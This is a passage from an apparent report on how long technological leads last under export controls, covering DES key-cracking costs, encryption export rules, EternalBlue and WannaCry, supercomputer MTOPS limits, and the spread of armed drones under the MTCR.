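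Two cases are too few to give a typical lag, and they are probably biased towards short lags. GCHQ and IBM disclosed their discoveries only after outsiders had made them too, so the comparison would miss anything an agency found in, say, 1974 that nobody outside has yet rediscovered.

### The falling price of a DES key

The critics' simpler objection to DES was that its key was too short. An attacker with one message and its encrypted version can try every key until one fits. There are 2⁵⁶ keys, about 72 quadrillion, and on average the right one turns up halfway through. According to the NSA's own Cold War history, the agency had wanted a 48-bit key and IBM a 64-bit one, and they compromised on 56 bits.

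In 1977, Diffie and Hellman designed on paper a $20 million machine that would try every DES key in a day. Defenders of DES thought it safe against almost any attack then feasible. The NSA's author wrote in 1981 that the agency was not breaking DES and knew no better attack than trying every key. He said he did not know whether the agency could break it, and that he would not say if he knew.

Michael Wiener, a Canadian engineer, published a far more detailed design in 1993. According to Wiener's *Efficient DES Key Search* (1994), a $1 million machine would find a key in 3.5 hours on average. Nobody admitted to building one until July 1998, when the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil-liberties group, won a public contest with its own machine. According to WordDisk's *Deep Crack*, the machine cost less than $250,000 and found the key in 56 hours. The group was lucky to find it after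 trying only about 27 percent of the keys. At that speed, the average search would take 104 hours.

By 2006 a university could afford a machine for cracking DES. *Breaking Ciphers with COPACOBANA*, by Kumar, Paar and colleagues, describes one made of 120 cheap reprogrammable chips, each testing 400 million keys per second. From 2012 customers no longer had to own the hardware, because the security researchers Moxie Marlinspike and David Hulton opened a website that ran through all the DES keys in about 26 hours and charged about $200.

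These machines differ in both price and speed, so the last column of the table gives the price of enough hardware to find one key per day on average. This is each machine's price multiplied by the average number of days it takes to find a key.

| Year | Machine | Price | Average time per key | Price of one key per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | Diffie and Hellman's design | $20 million | 12 hours | $10 million |
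| 1993 | Wiener's design | $1 million | 3.5 hours | $146,000 |
| 1998 | EFF machine, built | under $250,000 | 4.3 days | $1.1 million |
| 2006 | COPACOBANA, built | under $10,000 | under 9 days | $90,000 |
| 2012 | Rented machine | about $200 per key | 13 hours | not comparable |

The halving time between any two rows is the number of years between them divided by log₂(old price ÷ new price), a rearrangement of the earlier formula for falling cost.

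The price fell by a factor of about 69 in the 16 years between Diffie and Hellman's design and Wiener's, halving every 2.6 years on average. It fell by a factor of 12 between the EFF's machine and COPACOBANA, halving every 2.2 years. Wiener updated his design in 1998, and Kumar and colleagues give the new time as 35 minutes for the same $1 million. This was six times faster than his design of five years earlier, so the time halved every 1.9 years. All three figures are close to the two-year doubling in performance per dollar that Pilz and colleagues found for AI chips.

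The price appears to fall much more slowly when a paper design is compared with a working machine. Measured this way, it halved only every 4.3 years from 1977 to 2006, and the EFF's machine cost seven times as much per key as the one Wiener had described five years earlier. Diffie and Hellman had assumed a million purpose-built chips at mass-production prices, and Wiener also counted on special chips in large numbers. The EFF built a single machine and had to pay for its design as well. Measuring from a paper design to a working machine therefore underestimates how fast the capability is getting cheaper.

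Renting reduced the upfront cost of breaking keys far more than the cost per key. Diffie and Hellman's machine would have found about 3,650 keys in five years of continuous use, at roughly $5,500 each. The 2012 price was about 27 times lower. But a customer in 2012 needed only $200 to break a first key, 100,000 times less than the $20 million a buyer would have needed in 1977. Ordinary computers were still too slow to replace special hardware. By the COPACOBANA team's figures, a PC in 2006 tested about two million keys per second, so it would have needed about 570 years to find one key.

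This lag was unusually easy to extend in advance, because each extra bit of key doubles the attacker's work and so cancels out one halving of the price. IBM's 64-bit key would have been eight bits longer than the DES key. At 1.9 to 2.6 years per halving, those bits would have added 15 to 21 years, with only a slight burden on honest users.

Defenders had 21 years of warning between Diffie and Hellman's estimate and the EFF's machine, but for most of that time people went on buying DES equipment. In 1987 the NSA proposed a stronger cipher, but the banks had spent so much on DES that they asked to keep it. Diffie (1998) wrote in his foreword to the EFF's book about its machine that "cryptosystems have nine lives", and he expected people to go on using DES for decades. A few years later, *Experience Using a Low-Cost FPGA Design to Crack DES Keys* described a successful attack on a security device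 that banks used to protect their cash-machine networks. The attackers needed ten minutes with the device and a $995 circuit board. The government adopted a successor to DES in 2001 and withdrew the old standard in 2005.

### Encryption as a munition

American export law put encryption on the same list as missiles and tanks, so sending it abroad required a licence from the State Department. In July 1977 an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer tried to apply the law to ideas too. He wrote to the engineers' association IEEE on plain paper, warning that papers for a coming symposium on cryptography might need government approval. A journalist soon discovered where he worked, and the Senate decided to hold hearings.

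The agency's new director, Bobby Inman, then had a bill drafted that would have let a government board restrict sensitive cryptography research for up to five years, with prison for those who disobeyed. The bill made no progress in Congress. Inman instead persuaded academics to submit papers voluntarily to a committee, which asked for very few changes. The NSA had also hoped to influence which projects the National Science Foundation funded, but an official there refused. Some at the agency wanted to treat cryptography like nuclear research, which Congress had restricted by law, but according to the 1981 history, the public did not see cryptography as comparably dangerous.

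So the government stopped trying to control papers but kept controlling products. In 1992 it agreed to approve exports quickly if the key was no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, 65,536 times fewer than DES, and the EFF's machine could have tried them all in about 11 seconds. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a 40-bit message from the Netscape web browser without special hardware, using about 120 workstations for eight days.

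Encryption software spread abroad despite the export limits. In 1991 an American programmer, Phil Zimmermann, gave away an encryption program called PGP, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. Meanwhile, MIT Press had published the program's entire source code as a book. The export rules did not cover books, so anyone abroad could buy a copy, scan it and rebuild the program.

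The distinction between print and software also came up in court. The State Department allowed Philip Karn, an engineer, to export a textbook on cryptography but not a floppy disk containing the book's code. Karn sued and lost in 1996. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student who wanted to publish a cipher, also sued. A federal judge ruled in his case that same year that source code is speech, and an appeals court agreed in May 1999. The appeals court then decided to rehear the case, but the government changed its export rules before the rehearing, so no final judgment struck down the old ones.

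The government had already been relaxing its export limits in stages. At the end of 1996 it moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list of civilian goods with military uses, and let companies export 56-bit products if they promised to add a way for the authorities to recover keys. It dropped that condition in 1998. In January 2000 it allowed the export of most retail products with keys of any length, after a single review of each product.

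### What the export rules delayed

The export rules did not keep strong encryption from foreign governments or from anyone who looked for it. DES was published in 1975, and a March 1994 study counted 1,952 encryption products developed and distributed in 33 countries. Netscape had to limit the browser it sold abroad to 40-bit encryption, but an Australian programmer wrote a small free program that restored the full 128 bits.

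The export rules did delay ordinary people, who used whatever encryption came with their browser. Americans could get 128-bit encryption in Netscape's browser from 1995, while most customers abroad had to wait until 2000. Banks got an exemption in 1997. The delay of about five years for a typical foreign user may have been what the NSA wanted. When Inman asked his senior staff about public cryptography, one of the agency's codebreaking groups argued against even discussing it in public, in case other countries realised their systems were weak and bought better ones. An intelligence agency can gain a great deal from people who never change the default setting, but it is not known whether the NSA gained much from the 40-bit keys in exported browsers, so the benefit of the rules can't be estimated.

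Some of the harm from the export rules came to light fifteen years after they were relaxed. Companies had built web servers that could fall back to weak "export" encryption for foreign browsers, and many never removed the option. In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK, which let someone intercepting a connection trick modern software into using a 512-bit RSA key of the old export grade. In 1999, factoring a number of that size had taken 292 computers and a Cray supercomputer more than five months, according to Clayton's list of codebreaking records at Cambridge. By 2015 anyone could do it overnight on rented computers for about $100. More than a third of websites with valid security certificates were vulnerable at first, including the NSA's.

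Two months later another team described Logjam, a similar attack on weak versions of Diffie and Hellman's key exchange. It affected about 8 percent of the million most popular websites. Software companies fixed both flaws quickly, and there is no public evidence that criminals had exploited either on a large scale. Still, rules meant to weaken foreigners' encryption were endangering Americans in 2015, years after the rules had ended.

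### EternalBlue

The NSA also collected flaws in other people's software. One of its tools, EternalBlue, used a flaw in Microsoft Windows to break into computers over a network. Former officials told The Washington Post that the agency had used the tool for more than five years without telling Microsoft about the flaw. The NSA could spy with it during that time, but Windows users remained exposed to anyone else who found the same flaw.

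In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers announced that it had stolen NSA hacking tools. The agency warned Microsoft, which issued a patch on 14 March 2017. The group published one of the tools, EternalBlue, on 14 April. By 2 May criminals were using it to hijack computers and mine cryptocurrency. On 12 May, 28 days after the leak, a program called WannaCry used it to spread around the world. WannaCry locked the files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted roughly a third of the hospital trusts in England. The American and British governments blamed North Korea.

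A rival may have caught up even before the leak. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a Chinese group had been using versions of other NSA tools since March 2016, perhaps after capturing them during an American attack. For everyone else, theft and publication cut a lead of years to weeks. Unlike a stolen bomb design, a stolen program can be used as a weapon without having to build anything first.

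Microsoft had released a patch 59 days before WannaCry struck. Nearly all the infected computers ran Windows 7, which the free March patch covered, so their owners could have protected them. Hospitals and factories often delay such updates for fear of breaking equipment that depends on the computers. Microsoft gave users of the older Windows XP a free patch only on the day after the attack. On 27 June a second program, NotPetya, also used EternalBlue to infect machines that were still unpatched. The White House blamed the Russian military for NotPetya and put the damage at more than $10 billion.

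## 1976–2006: Supercomputers and the export limits that chased them

The American government set a maximum speed for exported computers, much as it set a maximum key length for exported encryption. Anyone selling a faster machine to the Soviet Union, China, India or another country the government distrusted needed a licence. Ordinary computers kept getting faster, so the government had to keep raising the limit. Between 1991 and 2002 it rose from 195 to 190,000 million theoretical operations per second, doubling about every 13 months. Buyers could still get more computing power than the limit allowed if they joined standard parts together.

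### From the Cray-1 to clusters

Cray Research delivered its first supercomputer, the Cray-1, in 1976, at a price of about $8 million. Other computers of the time mostly performed one operation per instruction, so adding two lists of 64 numbers took 64 separate add instructions, while the Cray-1 could do it with one. Its adding circuit worked like an assembly line, producing one result per clock tick, or 80 million a second. A multiplying circuit could work at the same time, for a theoretical peak of 160 million calculations per second, or 160 *megaflops*. Its designers kept every wire short so that signals arrived in time, and a refrigeration system carried away the heat.

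Later Crays had several such processors sharing one memory. They were easy to track because few customers could afford them and each machine needed the maker's engineers to install and run it.

Mass-produced microprocessors then caught up. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart explain in *Building on the Basics* (1995) that a competitive processor had come to cost billions of dollars to develop and manufacture, and only the markets for personal computers and office workstations were large enough to recover the money. Supercomputer companies therefore began building their machines from workstation chips. By 1995 a single-processor workstation could match or beat one processor of the Cray Y-MP, a late-1980s supercomputer.

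Users could also network ordinary computers into a *cluster* to share the work on a problem. This works well when the parts of the problem are independent, as in trying every key of a cipher. It works less well for a weather forecast, because the calculation for each patch of the map depends on results from neighbouring patches at every step. In the mid-1990s the networks between workstations were ten to a hundred times worse than the links inside a purpose-built parallel machine. Most of the programs researchers had tested sped up reasonably well on up to 8 or 12 workstations, but few gained much from additional machines.

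### From first place to a laptop

Since June 1993 the Top500 project has ranked the 500 fastest known computers twice a year by how quickly they solve a large set of equations. The first leader was a CM-5 at the Los Alamos laboratory, at 59.7 *gigaflops* (billions of calculations per second). By June 2001 a computer needed 67.8 gigaflops to take last place. ASCI Red, at the Sandia laboratory, led in June 1997 with 1.07 *teraflops* (trillions per second), and in June 2005 last place required 1.17 teraflops. Both leading speeds were too slow to make the list eight years later.

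Home hardware took about another ten years to reach the same speed. A good laptop processor of 2011 had four cores, each doing eight calculations per tick at 2.2 billion ticks per second, or about 70 gigaflops in theory. That was 18 years after the CM-5 took first place, but the comparison favours the laptop, because it sets the laptop's theoretical speed against the CM-5's measured speed of 59.7 gigaflops. The CM-5's theoretical peak was 131 gigaflops, which laptops passed in about 2013, after 20 years. Sony advertised its PlayStation 4 at 1.84 teraflops in the same year, 16 years after ASCI Red, but that figure was for calculations on shorter, less precise numbers.

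The Cray-1's lag was similar. *Export Controls* (1998), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), rates a personal computer with a 350 MHz Pentium II chip at 408 million operations per second. In theory, the PC was two and a half times as fast as the Cray-1, which came out 22 years earlier. If the PC cost $2,000, the price of a given speed had fallen by a factor of about 10,000, halving every 20 months. That is somewhat faster than for AI chips, where the price halves every two years.

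These are lags in peak speed, and a fast processor is of little use if data can't reach it quickly enough. In one NASA trial that Goodman and colleagues cite, slightly over half of the test programs were too big to run on any of the workstations.

### CoCom, MTOPS and the country tiers

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc. Any member could block another member's sale. Until the mid-1980s the American government controlled exports of nearly every computer to communist countries. It stopped controlling the first personal computers in January 1985 because manufacturers around the world were making millions of them.

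By then Japanese companies were building supercomputers too, so in 1984 the two governments agreed to coordinate their sales. For seven years they worked from a list of about ten named machines and added any new one that exceeded 100 megaflops. In 1991 they replaced the list with a general limit in *MTOPS*, millions of theoretical operations per second. An official could work out a machine's rating from its hardware specifications without running a program on it. For a single processing unit the formula was

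rating = operations per second × (1/3 + word length ÷ 96)

where the word length is the number of bits the unit handles at once. A 64-bit unit got full credit for its speed and a 32-bit unit two-thirds. Further rules combined the units of a larger machine.

CoCom broke up in 1994, when its members could no longer agree on whom to control. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, is voluntary, and members cannot block one another's sales. In January 1996 the United States sorted countries into four tiers. Tier 1, which included Western Europe, Japan and a few others, could buy any computer without a licence. Tier 2, which included South Korea and most of Latin America, could buy computers of up to 10,000 MTOPS. Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel were among the 50 countries in Tier 3, where the limit was 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military ones. Tier 4, which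 included Iran, Iraq and North Korea, faced a virtual embargo.

The table lists the main limits for restricted countries, drawn largely from GAO's reports and McLoughlin and Fergusson's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (Congressional Research Service, 2006).

| Date | Limit in MTOPS | What it governed | Common processor, in MTOPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 100 (megaflops) | Supercomputers | Intel 486, about 12 |
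| June 1991 | 195 | Supercomputers | Intel 486, about 12 |
| January 1993 | 12.5 | Ordinary licences | Intel 486, about 12 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | Supercomputers | Pentium, roughly 100 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | Tier 3, civilian buyers | Pentium II (1998), 408 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | Tier 3, civilian buyers | Power Mac G4, over 2,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | Tier 3, all buyers | Fastest mass-market chip, 3,000–4,000 |
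| January 2001 | 85,000 | Tier 3, all buyers | New chip, 6,100 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | Tier 3, all buyers | Itanium server chip, 6,500 |
| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops (new measure) | Tier 3, all buyers | Core 2 Duo, about 0.006 in the new measure |

In January 1993 two limits applied. A computer as fast as an Intel 486, a chip in ordinary office PCs, could need an export licence. One above 195 MTOPS also needed special safeguards, which could include round-the-clock surveillance of the machine and checks on its activity records. Within about a year the government had raised the lower limit to match the upper one.

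From 1994 to 2002, the table's limits for civilian buyers were only about 6 to 30 times the rating of one mass-market processor. Anyone who could make 30 such processors work together could get round the limits. The lower limits for military buyers sometimes affected a single PC. In 1999, Apple ran an advertisement showing its new Power Mac G4 surrounded by tanks, and boasted that the government had classified it as a weapon.

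### A floor and a ceiling

In 1995 the Commerce and Defense departments commissioned the study by Goodman and colleagues to get a better basis for choosing the speed limit. The researchers, who had about three months, reasoned that a limit makes sense only if some important military problems need very fast computers, if hostile countries have the skill to use the results, and if governments and sellers can keep track of the machines. They tested these conditions and found a range within which a workable limit had to lie.

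The bottom of the range, or *floor*, is the speed of the fastest computer that nobody can realistically keep from a determined buyer. A computer is harder to control if it is small, cheap and easy to upgrade, or if dealers sell it in large numbers. Companies' estimates of how many machines they could keep track of ranged from about 200 to several thousand. Upgrades were a particular problem. In 1994 Silicon Graphics sold a two-processor machine for $128,000 and an 18-processor version for $1.2 million, and a customer could turn the first into the second by plugging in more boards, without telling the company.

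Goodman and colleagues judged that such a machine became uncontrollable about two years after its launch, when many were in use and a second-hand market had developed. This put the floor at about 4,200 MTOPS in 1995, 4,800 in 1996 and 7,600 in 1997. The floor would be higher if a restricted country could build something faster itself, but as of 1995 none of the countries they examined could.

To find the upper end of the range, the *ceiling*, the researchers asked engineers for the slowest computer they could still do their work on. This was often far slower than the one they used. Lockheed designed the F-117A stealth aircraft on a 189 MTOPS mainframe, but its senior scientists thought a 0.8 MTOPS machine would have been just enough. The designers of the later F-22 fighter used a 958 MTOPS Cray, and their calculations were too detailed for a much weaker machine. The requirement for a given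 problem can only fall over time, as people find better methods. The ceiling is the lowest requirement that is still above the floor, because any higher limit would allow the export of computers powerful enough for that work.

A limit can work only while the floor is below the ceiling, as it was in 1995. Several military uses needed just over 7,000 MTOPS, including the design of underwater sound sensors and the processing of radar images. Others, such as battlefield weather forecasting, needed at least 10,000. A limit of 7,000 would restrict almost as many military uses as a limit of 4,000. However, the researchers forecast that the floor would pass 7,000 in 1997.

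Nuclear weapons design and codebreaking, the two traditional reasons for the controls, could already be done on computers too widely available to restrict. American scientists had designed the first atomic bombs with mechanical calculators, and a personal computer was enough for a basic design. More advanced weapons needed more computing, but they also needed data from nuclear tests, which a computer could not supply. Codebreaking had become easy to divide among cheap machines. Both reasons were probably stronger when the only fast computers were Crays.

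The government adopted the 7,000 MTOPS limit for civilian buyers in Tier 3 in January 1996 but announced no increase until July 1999. If the forecast was right, the limit was below the floor for about two years, and sellers were applying for licences to export machines that a determined buyer could get anyway. The forecast seems to have been roughly right. The study expected the floor to exceed 16,000 MTOPS before the end of the decade, and in August 2000 the White House expected a four-processor computer of about 24,000 MTOPS to reach the mass market that autumn.

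In 1998 Goodman, Wolcott and Patrick Homer published a follow-up, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, which judged the controls "still viable, although much weaker than in the past". Many military uses still needed fast computers, but it was becoming hard to find one that was extremely important, that a hostile country was likely to pursue effectively, and that would be much easier with a computer whose export could be controlled.

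### Objections from Congress

In its 1998 report, GAO accepted that technology was making control harder but found two serious faults in the 1995 study. First, the study offered no empirical evidence that machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were uncontrollable. The researchers had called the cost of tracking them intolerable without estimating it, and their tests for each factor were vague. Second, the study did not assess what Russia, China and others could do with faster computers, although the government had asked for that assessment.

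Goodman told GAO that the government did not collect the data such an assessment would need. The 1998 follow-up repeated the point. Its researchers had asked the national security agencies which countries could use fast computers for which purposes, and "received few answers". To account for upgrades, the researchers suggested that officials judge each machine by the highest speed it could reach with extra processors, regardless of its speed when it left the factory.

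GAO and the Commerce Department also disagreed about what it means for a computer to be available abroad. Under American law, *foreign availability* exists when suppliers outside the United States sell comparable goods without restriction and in sufficient quantity to make the controls useless. GAO found almost no such suppliers. Three Japanese companies competed worldwide and one German company had made a few sales to Tier 3 countries, but Japan and Germany both had export controls of their own. Commerce called this test a relic of the Cold War, since American computers were on sale everywhere. It added that computers were not a "choke point" for making weapons.

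Judging by the evidence from 1998, GAO was right that the United States and its allies still made nearly all the fast machines. This did not contradict Goodman and colleagues, whose floor depended on American machines passing through dealers and second-hand buyers, which can happen even if no foreign company makes anything comparable. GAO asked several agencies whether countries of concern had upgraded American computers past the limit, and the agencies gave it no evidence that any had. This counts somewhat against Goodman and colleagues' study, but an upgrade made without the seller's knowledge is hard to detect.

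In several known cases, computers reached buyers that the export limits were meant to exclude. In the late 1990s the Russian nuclear weapons laboratory at Sarov obtained 16 or 17 IBM computers without the required licence. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and paid an $8.5 million fine. After two years of negotiation, Russia agreed to move the machines to a new commercial computing centre in the same town. Investigators also found a Sun Microsystems computer at a Chinese military research institute in Changsha, which had bought it from a distributor in Hong Kong. That computer went back to the United States.

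A House Select Committee chaired by Christopher Cox examined the Chinese purchases and released a public version of its report in May 1999. The committee argued that fast computers were important for many military purposes and essential for some, and that Chinese organisations working on missiles, submarines and aircraft had obtained them from the United States. It admitted that it had limited information about how China was using them. It said that buyers had evaded the controls, that state companies and the army were hard to tell apart, and that China had resisted inspections. Inspections could in any case show only that a computer was where it should be, and the Energy Department's laboratories told GAO that a computer's use was easy to conceal.

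The committee also reported that Chinese users were joining slower machines into clusters, which makes its case for tighter controls less convincing. From January 1996 to September 1997, China and Hong Kong bought 159 American computers rated above 2,000 MTOPS, 77 of which went to China. GAO put the combined rating of those 77 at about 239,000 MTOPS. Together, 585 ordinary Pentium II computers would have had the same rating, but they would have been much worse at problems such as weather forecasting.

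Congress had already tightened the rules in November 1997 with a law that required companies to give the government ten days' notice before sending a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. The law also required officials to visit every such machine afterwards. In January 2002 a Commerce official testified that about 700 of these visits were overdue, some of them to computers that were by then slow enough to export without a licence.

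### Why the government replaced MTOPS

Two years after criticizing the Stanford study, GAO concluded that the system of export limits didn't work. Its *Export Controls* (2000) reports that people had already built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, two and a half times the new Tier 3 limit of 28,000. One cluster pictured in the report was at a research centre in India, a Tier 3 country. Los Alamos officials said that people in China and India knew how to build clusters. They said running one was harder than building it, because the owner had to schedule jobs and move data without the software that a supercomputer maker supplies.

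The government had chosen 28,000 MTOPS because it expected an eight-processor machine rated at 26,000 to be widely available within months. The law also required the president to tell Congress about every potential military use of the computers that a new limit would release from control. GAO counted 172 known military uses for computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, and the president's report mentioned 22 of them.

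MTOPS had also become a poor measure of a single machine's performance. It depended heavily on the processor's clock speed and left out how quickly data moved between the processor, memory and other parts of the computer. By 1997 specialists had found that a machine's actual performance could differ from its rating by a factor of two. There was no official way to rate a cluster.

Experts disagreed about what should follow. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, said that no measure would work and wanted to abolish the limits. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, thought controls on software would be more reliable. In January 2001, President Clinton recommended that the next administration ask Congress to repeal the rules it had passed. But in May 2003 the House voted against repeal by 217 to 207.

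In December 2005 the Wassenaar members agreed on a new measure, *adjusted peak performance*, which the United States adopted the following April. It counts only additions and multiplications on numbers of at least 64 bits, in teraflops, then multiplies the result by 0.9 for processors that work on whole lists of numbers, as the Cray-1 did, and by 0.3 for others. The limit of 0.75 therefore allowed a machine made of ordinary processors to reach 2.5 teraflops, more than twice the speed at which ASCI Red had led the world nine years earlier. The new measure was still a theoretical speed, and critics pointed out that it did not address the wider problem of fast-changing technology in a global market. The American controls on AI chips that began in 2022 also rely partly on theoretical speed.

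### India and the PARAM

Goodman and colleagues report that the Indian weather bureau got a Cray X-MP in 1986, under safeguards that kept other scientists from using it. After the United States refused to sell India another Cray for general research, Indian engineers set out to build their own supercomputer from parts they could buy.

India could not make competitive chips, so PARAM's designers had little choice but to join many foreign ones together, using Intel's i860 for calculation and a British chip, the transputer, to pass data between them. The PARAM 8600 of 1992 had 64 processors and a theoretical peak of 1.5 gigaflops. That put it between Cray's largest X-MP of 1984, at a little under 1 gigaflop, and its Y-MP of 1988, at about 2.7. By this measure, India was four to eight years behind Cray. Users would have found the gap wider, since programs had to be rewritten to run well on so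 many processors, and the centre responsible for PARAM employed over a hundred software developers.

The refusal may have delayed Indian scientists without access to the weather bureau's machine by up to six years, from 1986 to 1992. Part of that delay might have happened anyway, because the high price of a Cray was one of the reasons India turned to its own design. India also had to wait for the i860 chip, which Intel introduced in about 1989, and completed its own machine about three years later.

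The refusal probably prompted India to start building its own supercomputers, but India succeeded because it could use mass-produced chips, which the controls did not cover effectively. The story is therefore weaker evidence that export controls backfire than people often suggest. India did gain an industry, and by 1995 it had installed more than 30 PARAM systems, some of them in Canada, Germany and Russia. But in 1998 American officials still believed that the PARAM reached only about 2,000 MTOPS, although India had not let them test it, and American manufacturers were by then selling machines several times faster.

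China moved more slowly. In 1978 a military university in Changsha began work on a machine like the Cray-1. The Chinese machine passed its tests in 1983, but its successor did not reach 400 megaflops until 1992, when the PARAM's peak was about four times as high. By then Chinese institutes were also turning to Western microprocessors.

### How far the controls held back Soviet computing

Soviet engineers had been combining processors since the early 1960s, hoping that using many would make up for each one being slow. Their most powerful machine in regular production was the Elbrus-2 of the mid-1980s. Its ten processors had a combined peak of 94 megaflops, compared with 160 for the Cray-1 about ten years earlier. By this measure, the Soviets lagged by more than a decade in supercomputers, somewhat longer than the eight or nine years the CIA estimated for semiconductors. Observers in 1998 put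 Russia anywhere from three to ten years behind the West.

Goodman and colleagues consider the Cold War controls effective "beyond reasonable expectations", because there were few known cases of the Soviet bloc secretly acquiring and using a Western supercomputer. The controls still allowed some sales. In the 1970s the Ford administration let Control Data sell several large computers to the Soviet oil and gas industry, and the Carter and Reagan administrations later cancelled other sales for political reasons. McLoughlin and Fergusson think the poor technology found in the Soviet bloc after its collapse revealed the impact of CoCom, but a badly run industry could also explain it.

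Other evidence does point to problems inside the Soviet Union. Its chip industry could not make enough fast, reliable parts. Its computer scientists tried an unusually wide range of designs, partly to appear equal to the West, but produced few machines that customers could use. Russian engineers began building with Western chips when some became available around 1990, but the country still did not catch up. The institute behind the Elbrus made four units of a faster machine in the early 1990s and stopped because nobody could pay for more. But the economy was collapsing at the time, so the failure to catch up doesn't show what an open market would have done for Soviet computing ten years earlier.

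The answer also depends on whether the Soviet Union would have bought its computers or built them. Without the controls, a laboratory with the money for a Cray in 1977 could have had one within a year or two, so the controls may explain most of its ten-year delay. For engineers trying to build an equivalent, weak Soviet chip-making probably mattered more. The controls may have added to that weakness by keeping out Western manufacturing equipment, but nobody has managed to separate the two effects.

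## 1987–2026: Armed drones and stealth aircraft

The American government kept raising its limits on computer exports as computers got faster, but the limit on large drones that it agreed with its allies in 1987 did not change for decades. In 2010 only the United States, Britain and Israel had armed drones. By the end of 2023 one Turkish company had exported them to 33 countries, and Ukrainian volunteers were assembling small explosive drones at home. Stealth aircraft, which the United States also had first, spread much more slowly. China's first stealth fighter entered service in 2017, 34 years after the American F-117A.

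### The Predator and the missile rules

The Predator began as a reconnaissance aircraft. It had a propeller and a 115-horsepower piston engine, and could stay in the air for over 24 hours while a crew on the ground flew it by radio or satellite. According to MiGFlug's *General Atomics MQ-1 Predator*, engineers fitted it with Hellfire missiles in 2000–2001, and it made its first armed strikes in Afghanistan in late 2001. The U.S. Air Force's *MQ-1B Predator* lists a price of $20 million, in 2009 dollars, for four aircraft with a ground station and satellite link, or $5 million per aircraft.

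By then the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) already covered drones. The United States and six other countries set up this voluntary arrangement in 1987 to limit the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It now has 35 members. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) explains its two categories. Category I covers missiles and drones that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km, and members should apply "a strong presumption to deny" any request to export them. Category II includes all other drones with a range of at least 300 km, and members have more freedom to approve their export.

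Treating drones as missiles made sense at the time. The political scientist Michael Horowitz (2017) explains that the drones of 1987 were mostly short-range surveillance devices or one-way targets for testing missiles. Later drones flew home after each mission, like piloted aircraft, which the MTCR does not cover.

The United States sold very few armed drones. By April 2018 it had approved sales only to Britain, Italy and France, according to CNAS (2018), a Washington think tank. The MTCR only partly explains this restraint. It discouraged sales of drones that could carry 500 kg for 300 km, which included the Reaper but not its smaller predecessor, the Predator. The Predator weighed 512 kg empty and 1,020 kg fully loaded, which left 508 kg for fuel and weapons together. American officials could therefore have sold armed Predators under the MTCR's looser rules, but they mostly chose not to.

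### Chinese and Turkish sellers

China is not a member of the MTCR, though it agreed in 1992 to follow its guidelines. It says its export drones fall just below the Category I limit, but press and expert reports say that some exceed it. In Majalla's *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global*, Horowitz, Joshua Schwartz and Matthew Fuhrmann count 18 countries that obtained armed drones between 2011 and 2019. Eleven of them bought from China, while the United States exported armed drones only to France. Buyers of American drones had to promise to respect international law and not to use the drones unlawfully against their own people. China imposed fewer conditions, and nine of its eleven customers were not democracies.

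Turkey first bought drones and then learned to make them. From 1993 it used American surveillance drones against the PKK, a Kurdish armed group. The Turkish company Baykar began developing its own in 2000, and in 2004 the government started offering large contracts to private firms. The Turkish military first used Baykar's TB2 in 2014, 13 years after the first armed Predator strikes. Crisis Group's *Türkiye’s Growing Drone Exports* (2024) suggests that each new round of Western arms sanctions, which began after Turkey's intervention in Cyprus in 1974, encouraged production at home. As with India's supercomputers, the restrictions were only part of the reason, because Turkey was also fighting the PKK.

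Armed drones of the TB2's size had hardly become cheaper in twenty years, but far more countries could now find someone willing to sell them one. Crisis Group puts the TB2's price at about $5 million, which is also about what the Predator cost. Writers often attribute the TB2's success to its price, which is well below the Reaper's $20 million (Crisis Group) or $32 million (Asia Times, *The Turkish drones winning the Ukraine war*, 2022), but the Reaper is a much larger aircraft and the Predator is a closer match. Some customers have also paid more for the TB2. Shephard Media calculates from Poland's 2021 contract that each aircraft cost $9 million to $11 million. Nor does performance explain the TB2's success, since Péria-Peigne (2023), in *TB2 Bayraktar*, finds nothing exceptional about it.

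Most of these buyers acquired armed drones without learning to make them. Baykar's customers depend on Turkey for ammunition, spare parts and software, and the company's staff sometimes stay for a year or more to train them.

### Did the MTCR slow the spread?

In 2017 the American government began asking the other MTCR members to relax the rules. In July 2020 it announced on its own that it would treat some Category I drones that flew slower than 800 km/h as Category II. Kimball (2020), in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules*, notes that American arms manufacturers had lobbied for such a change for years. The Biden administration kept the policy. In September 2025 the State Department said it would review drone exports the same way it reviews fighter aircraft exports. According to The Jerusalem Post, this made it possible for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 Reapers. The Arms Control Association's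 *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* quotes an American official as saying the United States would lead the market "instead of ceding that space to Turkey and China". In 1998 Congress's auditors had looked for similar foreign competition in supercomputers and found almost none.

CNAS's *Proliferated Drones* concludes that American restraint "has not significantly slowed drone proliferation", because countries could buy from China or Israel. The best statistical evidence comes from *Who's prone to drone?* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2022), a study of which countries sought and obtained armed drones from 1994 to 2019. Before 2011, democracies and non-democracies were about equally likely to obtain them. After that, non-democracies became significantly more likely to do so, a change the researchers attribute to China's entry into the market.

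If Chinese sales made such a difference, a shortage of sellers had probably been holding some countries back, though the study does not test the MTCR directly. The MTCR and American caution may therefore have delayed the spread of armed drones for up to ten years after 2001. Some of that delay would have happened anyway, because few other countries could yet make such aircraft. Once China was selling them, American refusals mainly led buyers to other sellers.

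### Explosive drones from hobby parts

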